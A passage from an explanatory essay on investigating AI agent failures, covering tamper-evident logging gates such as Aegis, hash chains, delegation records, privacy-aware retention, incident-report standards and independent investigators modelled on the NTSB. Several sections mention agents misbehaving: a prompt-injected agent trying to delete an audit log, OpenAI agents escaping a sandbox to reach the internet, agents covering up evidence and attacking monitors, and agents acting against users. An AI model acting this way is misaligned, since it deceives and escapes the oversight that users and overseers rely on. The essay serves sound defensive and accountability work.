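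O'Neill also thinks disclosure can make matters worse. Large amounts of unsorted information may confuse people who cannot assess it. People who know that everything they write will become public may write evasively, as head teachers do when they give bland references. Detailed reporting also takes time from real work, and doctors complain that record-keeping leaves them less time to listen to patients. She notes that reported trust fell in the same years that transparency and auditing expanded.

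The claim that trust has fallen is the weakest part of her argument. She acknowledges there isn't very good evidence that people trust less than they used to, only that they tell pollsters they do. If the decline is uncertain, it cannot show that transparency failed. Even a real decline might have had other causes, or might have been larger without the new rules.

Her argument about unsorted information is much stronger, and it applies well to AI agents. The digoxin patient would gain little from a thousand-page trace of the agent's run. Even the professional researchers who took part in PaperTrail found the extra evidence tiring to use.

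But the best reply to O'Neill draws on her own view that people place trust well when they can trace specific information to a source and check whether that source is reliable. For an AI agent, this checking usually depends on a record. If the vendor says that a three-week-old kidney result caused the overdose, checking that claim means comparing it with the logged laboratory query. A missing log makes deception harder to detect, so even someone who cares only about deception has a reason to want the log kept. Her argument counts against giving the public every log, but it does little to weaken the case for keeping them.

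Others can also check on the public's behalf. O'Neill favours "intelligent accountability", in which institutions explain their conduct to independent judges with the time and experience to assess it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) proposes something similar for AI. It argues that companies' internal safety work does not produce public trust because outsiders cannot verify it, and that independent certification could turn complicated evidence into a signal that buyers, regulators and investors can use. Food safety, finance and healthcare already use certification for this purpose. A hospital choosing between two vendors could compare their certificates without reading either company's logs.

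But the public then has to trust the certifier. O'Neill accepts that there is no complete answer to who guards the guardians, but some arrangements are easier to trust than others. For instance, OpenAI could remove material from Wijk and colleagues' report, so readers could not judge the deletions for themselves.

Certification could also encourage organisations to work towards whatever is easiest to measure, a habit O'Neill criticises in hospitals and schools. If a certificate depended on the share of actions that an agent logs, the insurer whose log covered every action but had no field for approvals would pass, even though the log could not show whether a manager had approved any of its largest payments.

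## Better records and independent investigators

Many of the gaps in the earlier examples come from choices made before the harm, such as leaving approvals out of the insurer's log. Better records therefore have to start with the software that writes them. Independent investigators also need the power to obtain those records. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to ask OpenAI for every file.

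### Recording at the point of action

An agent's scaffold usually passes a tool call straight from the model to the outside software. A gate is a program that sits between the two, decides whether to let each call through, and logs the decision. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source gate that works with 14 common frameworks for building agents. Aegis extracts all the text from a call's arguments, compares it with 22 patterns that suggest an attack, and checks the call against the deployer's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a person to review, and the agent can do nothing else while it waits.

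In one of their examples, hidden text causes an agent that is summarising customer feedback to send a database command that would delete the audit log. An ordinary monitoring tool records a command only after the agent has attempted it, when the log may already be gone. A gate can stop the command before it runs. It also logs the reviewer's decision on each call it holds, information that is missing for the insurer's 20 largest payments.

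Aegis links its entries in a hash chain, so each entry's code depends on all the entries before it. The real calculation, SHA-256, is too long to do by hand, so the example below instead multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The entries come from the digoxin case. The last column shows the codes if somebody changes the drafted dose from 250 to 125.

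| Entry | Number | Original code | Code after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:10, agent reads a kidney score of 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 06:10, agent drafts 250 micrograms | 250 | 740 | 615 |
| 07:42, Dr Hale approves 250 micrograms | 250 | 430 | 555 |

An employee of the agent's vendor might make this change so that Dr Hale appears to have doubled a safe draft. An investigator who recalculates the codes gets 615 for the second entry, but the log contains 740. If the employee replaces 740 with 615, the third entry's code no longer matches, because it should now be 555. He would have to replace that code and every later one. With this simple calculation, he could instead choose a number that leaves the code unchanged, such as 1,250, but nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

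Someone who can rewrite the whole log could still recalculate every code. Aegis therefore signs each entry with a private key, and nobody without the key can produce valid signatures for the new codes. The signatures protect the hospital from tampering by outsiders, but not by a vendor that holds the key.

The remedy is to send the latest code to somebody the vendor doesn't control. If the hospital's auditor had received the code 430 on Tuesday morning, the vendor could not later have presented a log ending in 555. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) compares ways to do this, including a timestamping service, a public log and a blockchain, and rates the blockchain as the most expensive per entry. A timestamping service would probably be enough for a hospital.

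An outside copy also guards against deletion. When *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) tested a similar log, the checks caught every kind of edit to an entry but missed the removal of entries from the end, because nothing recorded how long the log should be. In the example, someone could delete Dr Hale's approval and the two remaining entries would still match.

### Speed, false alarms and storage

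The median delay of 8.3 milliseconds that Nian and colleagues report comes from a test in which Yuan and colleagues sent 1,000 consecutive calls through a local installation of Aegis. For 99% of these calls, the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds. One of the paper's charts gives slightly different figures, including a median of 8.1 milliseconds, but the difference is too small to matter. The delay would add about a second to a run with 100 tool calls, whereas a model usually takes 1 to 30 seconds for each response. A gate on a distant server would be slower because each call would have to travel over a network.

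False alarms are a bigger concern. Of 500 harmless calls, Aegis wrongly flagged six, or 1.2%. All six were legitimate database queries containing an "or" condition, which also appears in a common attack. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%. It could be higher in a hospital whose agent often searches for patients taking either of two drugs. At 1.2%, an agent that made 10,000 harmless calls a day would cause 120 false alarms daily. The deployer can exempt a tool from a pattern, but would then lose some protection against real attacks on that tool.

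Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in the test, but Yuan and colleagues built those attacks from known techniques and acknowledge that their rules may miss new ones. No one outside the group has confirmed these results. Nian and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Aegis, rely on it to argue that good records are practical. They acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case.

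Sealing the records adds little delay or data by itself. *Agent Flight Recorder* measured a median delay of 48 microseconds and 512 extra bytes per entry, so the insurer's 116,800 entries would take up about 60 megabytes a year. Storing what the agent read takes more space. *Proof of Execution* (2026) estimates that tool responses, retrieved documents and the model's input could add 10 to 100 times the size of the basic record. Combining figures from different programs gives only a rough estimate, but even the higher one is about 6 gigabytes a year for the insurer. Storage is therefore a weak reason for an ordinary business not to keep logs. Reviewing flagged calls and protecting the stored data are likely to cost much more.

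### What a signed entry leaves open

A valid signature shows that nobody has changed an entry since the software signed it, but not that the entry is true. In the digoxin case, the log would preserve a kidney score that was three weeks out of date. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) makes a related distinction in *NovaFabric*, which describes an open-source recorder for agents. A signature identifies the key that sealed a record, while a timestamp shows that the record existed by a certain time. The recorder can therefore report that a record is intact but not trusted, for example because nobody can confirm who owns the key.

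The log may also be incomplete, because Aegis records only the calls that pass through it. If an agent writes its own short program to contact the pharmacy directly, the log will have no entry for the order. The deployer can reduce this risk by blocking every other route out of the agent's environment, although OpenAI's agents reached the internet from a sandbox meant to prevent it.

An agent may attack the system that records its actions. METR argued in October 2026 that developers should treat monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Later that month, it reported that a tester from METR and another from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found new vulnerabilities.

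Designers must also decide what an agent should do when the recorder breaks. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder lets the agent continue by default, so a fault does not interrupt the work but may leave a gap in the log. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for tying agents' actions to signed permissions, sets a target of a log entry for every call, even when parts of the system fail, and treats any gap as a defect. It does not report having met that target.

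When the recorder fails, the better choice depends on the action. A bank can usually delay a payment for a few minutes while its staff repair the recorder. A hospital may not be able to delay an urgent drug, but a doctor can write the order herself, which leaves an ordinary record of who chose the dose.

### Linking an action to a person

In both hospital examples, the records named a doctor or a shared connection instead of the agent. The simplest remedy is to give each agent its own account. The digoxin patient's chart could then read "drafted by the dosing agent, approved by Dr Hale", and the access log would show which program opened the kidney result at 6:10.

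An account of this kind identifies the agent but not the person who gave it the task. A signed delegation record can identify that person. Suppose the doctor on duty signs a statement that allows the prescription agent to renew her patients' existing drugs until 8 a.m., at no more than the current dose. The agent passes part of the job to a supplier's ordering agent and adds a second signed statement, which can narrow the permission but not widen it. The pharmacy checks both signatures and the limits, then stores the statements with the order. It would reject a double dose of the blood thinner. If it accepted an order that later caused harm, its records would identify the doctor even if the hospital had lost its log.

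*AIP* (2026) proposes chains of this kind for agents that use MCP and A2A, two standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other. It predicts that the size of the record and the time needed to check it will grow in proportion to the number of links. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, all the checks on a request with one tool call together took an average of 174 microseconds. The test ran on one laptop and did not cover heavy use or thousands of agents. Commercial tools are adding similar features. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes a toolkit that gives agents cryptographic identities and identifies the agent on every tool call.

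Even a complete chain can mislead. If the hospital's software signed a standard permission whenever Dr Hale logged in, every action would trace back to her, whether or not she knew what she had authorised. Investigators would still need to know how each signature came about.

Getting companies to cooperate is probably harder than the cryptography. Nian and colleagues consider capturing the full chain without making every developer use the same log format an unsolved problem. They also ask how several companies, each with part of the trace, could reach a joint finding without any one company seeing the whole record. The US Consolidated Audit Trail took more than 14 years to link orders between brokers and exchanges, even though regulators could compel them to take part. The pharmacy would have to pay for changes to its software, while the hospital would get much of the benefit.

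### Keeping evidence without exposing patients

An investigator would like to see everything the agent read. In a hospital, this includes test results, doctors' notes and messages about patients, so a full log duplicates much of the medical record. More employees and suppliers may be able to open it, and a thief could steal information about thousands of people from it. The log also adds to the hospital's legal exposure.

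Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also limits record-keeping by requiring organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. It makes exceptions to the right to erasure for legal duties and legal claims, which would help a hospital keep records after an incident. These exceptions would not justify keeping every patient's data indefinitely in case something went wrong.

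Nian and colleagues argue that cost and privacy are reasons to design evidence carefully, not to do without it. They suggest recording selectively, redacting, encrypting, and storing hashes in place of some content, but concede that they have not established which of these methods preserve enough detail for an audit. This uncertainty matters because the inputs contain much of the private material, and when Chen and colleagues removed fields from traces, removing the inputs made the most difference.

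Tiered retention is a partial answer. A hospital could divide its agent's log as follows, with periods that are only illustrative.

| Part of the log | Contents | Kept for | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | Times, order numbers, tools, drafted and signed doses, approvals | As long as a patient can sue | Safety staff |
| Full content | Test results, notes, the model's input and output | One year, or longer after an incident | Two key-holders acting together |
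| Login secrets | Only an identifier for each password or token | As long as the outline | Safety staff |

Suppose the digoxin patient complains after 18 months. The outline would show that the agent drafted 250 micrograms and that Dr Hale signed the draft unchanged, which rules out her having altered a safe draft. It would not show whether the agent had an old kidney result. If the hospital had also kept the date of each blood sample in the outline, the officer could check this, and the hospital would be storing hardly any extra private information. A hospital can decide which fields to keep by listing the likely explanations for an accident in advance and identifying which entry would test each one.

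Redaction needs similar planning. If a hospital replaces every name with the same blank, an investigator can't tell when two entries concern the same patient. Using a consistent code for each patient keeps that link while hiding the name, provided the hospital stores the list matching codes to names elsewhere.

Deleting text can also break a hash chain, because the remaining entry no longer matches its code. To avoid this, the hospital can put only a hash of the text in the chain and store the text separately. It can delete the text when its retention period ends, and an investigator can still verify everything else. However, a plain hash does not hide short entries. There are only a few plausible doses of digoxin, so an employee could hash each one and see which matched. Adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

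A hospital could also encrypt its records with two keys, keeping one and giving the other to an outside custodian. Neither could then read the full content alone, and the system could log each time they opened it. The custodian would need a copy of the data too, because encryption does not stop the hospital from deleting its own.

The legal risk remains, since a court could order both key-holders to open the log. US law offers hospitals a useful compromise. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects certain safety analyses from use in lawsuits, but not the patient's medical record or other original records. The officer could discuss her hospital's mistakes frankly in a protected analysis, while the patient's lawyers could still seek the log. This may not satisfy a hospital that wants as little evidence as possible, but avoiding a claim is a poor reason to leave a patient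 without an explanation.

### Standard incident reports

Investigators can compare accidents only if reports describe them in the same way. Pustozerova and colleagues propose 17 items for reports about attacks on agents.

| Subject | Items |
|---|---|
| The agent and its run | Messages with the user; reasoning; source or version of outside data; data read and written; autonomy allowed by design; autonomy used in the incident |
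| What the agent could do | Trust boundaries; available tools; tools used, with arguments and responses; actions on the operating system; agent's identity; delegation chain; authentication tokens |
| How its parts worked together | Planned arrangement of agents; agents that took part; coordination protocols; messages between agents |

Several items cover both what the designers intended and what happened. Having both would have helped in the dispute over the Amazon outage, where outsiders could not tell whether the coding agent Kiro normally needed approval or had acted without it.

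The list is less complete for ordinary errors because Pustozerova and colleagues designed it for attacks. It has no separate item for the exact version of the model, which Ezell and colleagues want in every report. An organisation should identify an authentication token in a report without including the token itself, because a thief could use the token if the report leaked.

Detailed reports create other risks. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could attack a company to force it to disclose confidential information in a compulsory report. A competitor might also combine published statistics with its own reports to work out what happened to a rival. The researchers therefore distinguish the evidence a company should log from the smaller amount it should disclose, and suggest different levels of detail for the public, for technical reconstruction and for courts.

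They also favour fixed categories over written accounts, which are harder to make anonymous. Fixed categories would protect patients but could hide the cause, as the "injury" category did for HeartFlow's heart scan. A regulator could receive the written account in confidence and publish only the categories.

Buyers can ask some of these questions before an accident. Nian and colleagues propose an "Auditability Card" on which a developer states which actions and phases of a run the system records, which rules an auditor can check, how far responsibility can be traced, what protects the log, and what happens if the log is missing. In their sample card for Aegis, they acknowledge that the system does not cover delegation chains and has no built-in way to recover lost logs. A hospital could require a card from every vendor at little cost, but someone would still have to check the answers.

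International guidance also treats records as part of an agent's design. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, researchers, AI developers and government institutes published ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The three principles for the design stage are auditability, traceable identity and giving an agent only the access it needs. The contributors acknowledged that practices are less mature for systems of several agents and for tools from many suppliers. The guidance is voluntary, and the contributors concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents but that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

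### What an independent investigator needs

In July 2026, about two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that AI companies track such incidents and thoroughly investigate the worst, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access these researchers would need. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

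The table compares METR's request with the access that Wijk and colleagues had at OpenAI and with the powers of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates air accidents.

| | METR's request | Access at OpenAI | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system itself | Run every model involved and recreate the behaviour | No use of the main model | Examine and test the aircraft and its parts |
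| Records | Full transcripts, or the environments needed to rebuild the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, on request | Take the flight recorders and demand other records |
| Staff | Interviews | Discussions with nine researchers | Subpoena witnesses |
| Deeper causes | Search the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope | Examine design, maintenance and pilot training |
| Publication | Findings from, or reviewed by, independent researchers | OpenAI could remove material that was not public | The agency publishes its own findings |

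For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests retraining a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This could give much stronger evidence of a cause than reading transcripts, but would be very expensive for a large model. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

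The most important difference in the table is that the NTSB can investigate without a company's permission. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the LessWrong forum's copy of Wijk and colleagues' report, argued that if AI companies do not grant investigators such access voluntarily, legislators should consider making investigations compulsory for incidents above a set level of severity.

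Air-accident investigators also work under rules that make their powers easier to accept. The NTSB works to prevent accidents, and it can recommend changes but not order them. Manufacturers and airlines help with the technical work under its direction, but their lawyers and insurers may not take part. Nobody may use the agency's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The agency can publish a transcript of a cockpit voice recording but not the recording itself. Similar rules could allow someone investigating an AI failure to read patients' data or a model's full reasoning without publishing either.

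But the NTSB also depends on recorders that airliners must carry. An investigator with the same powers could question a hospital's staff and test its agent's software, but could not obtain a log if the agent hadn't kept one.

### Protecting people who report

Investigators also need people to report incidents to them. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend learning from the EU's aviation reporting rules, Regulation 376/2014, which combine compulsory and voluntary reporting. The rules require the removal of identifying details and follow a principle called "just culture", under which employers should not punish staff for honest mistakes but may still act against gross negligence or deliberate violations.

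This could help in the digoxin case. Doctors on other wards could report bad drafts they had corrected before anyone was hurt, and the officer might find a pattern before the overdose. Dr Hale could admit, without expecting to lose her job, that she had signed 30 drafts in a hurry. The protection would cover her, not the vendor, and would not reduce what a court could award the patient.

Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 address parts of the problem. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would prohibit employers from retaliating against workers who report AI security vulnerabilities or AI-related violations of the law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems, with access to material such as code and training data. As introduced, neither bill would create an agency to investigate individual accidents. METR's president,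 Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony about agent incidents on September 30, 2026.

### The case against a new agency

The strongest objection to a new agency for investigating AI failures is that existing bodies understand the setting better. Investigating an overdose requires knowing how wards work and how digoxin affects patients with kidney problems, and investigating a wrong payment requires understanding banking. In 2023, England created the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, with powers partly inspired by air-accident investigation. Within two years, a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended moving its work into the main care regulator to help simplify a crowded system of safety organisations. Another agency could make such a system more confusing.

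Serious air accidents are rare and hard to miss, whereas AI agents could make thousands of small errors that nobody notices. A new agency could not investigate them all. It could investigate only deaths, large losses and attacks on other organisations, but it might then miss a fault that caused many small errors.

An investigator's files would be a security risk as well. METR (2026) sorts the material it holds into four levels of sensitivity. Hidden reasoning and unreleased models are in the third level, while details of training and companies' internal incidents can be in the most sensitive one. Attackers stole one of METR's keys to public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An agency could lower the risk by examining the most sensitive files on the developer's premises, as Wijk and colleagues did at OpenAI.

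Some companies might also cooperate less if the law compelled them. OpenAI let outsiders in ten days after it discovered its agents' role, and a formal inquiry might have spent that time negotiating with lawyers. Still, companies may cooperate even under compulsion, as aircraft manufacturers routinely do with the NTSB. A voluntary system also leaves out any company that chooses not to invite outsiders. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so outside researchers may find access harder to get than money.

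A national AI agency would probably be excessive for investigating a single overdose or a missing £38,400. The hospital and the furniture maker mainly need a way to get evidence from the developer. Lawmakers could give existing health and financial regulators the power to demand an agent's logs, its version history and secure access to the model, and fund a shared team of specialists to help them. That would cost less than a new agency and keep medical and banking experts in charge. It would work less well for an incident like the Hugging Face attack, which was in neither sector, or for a fault in one model that harmed both patients and bank customers.
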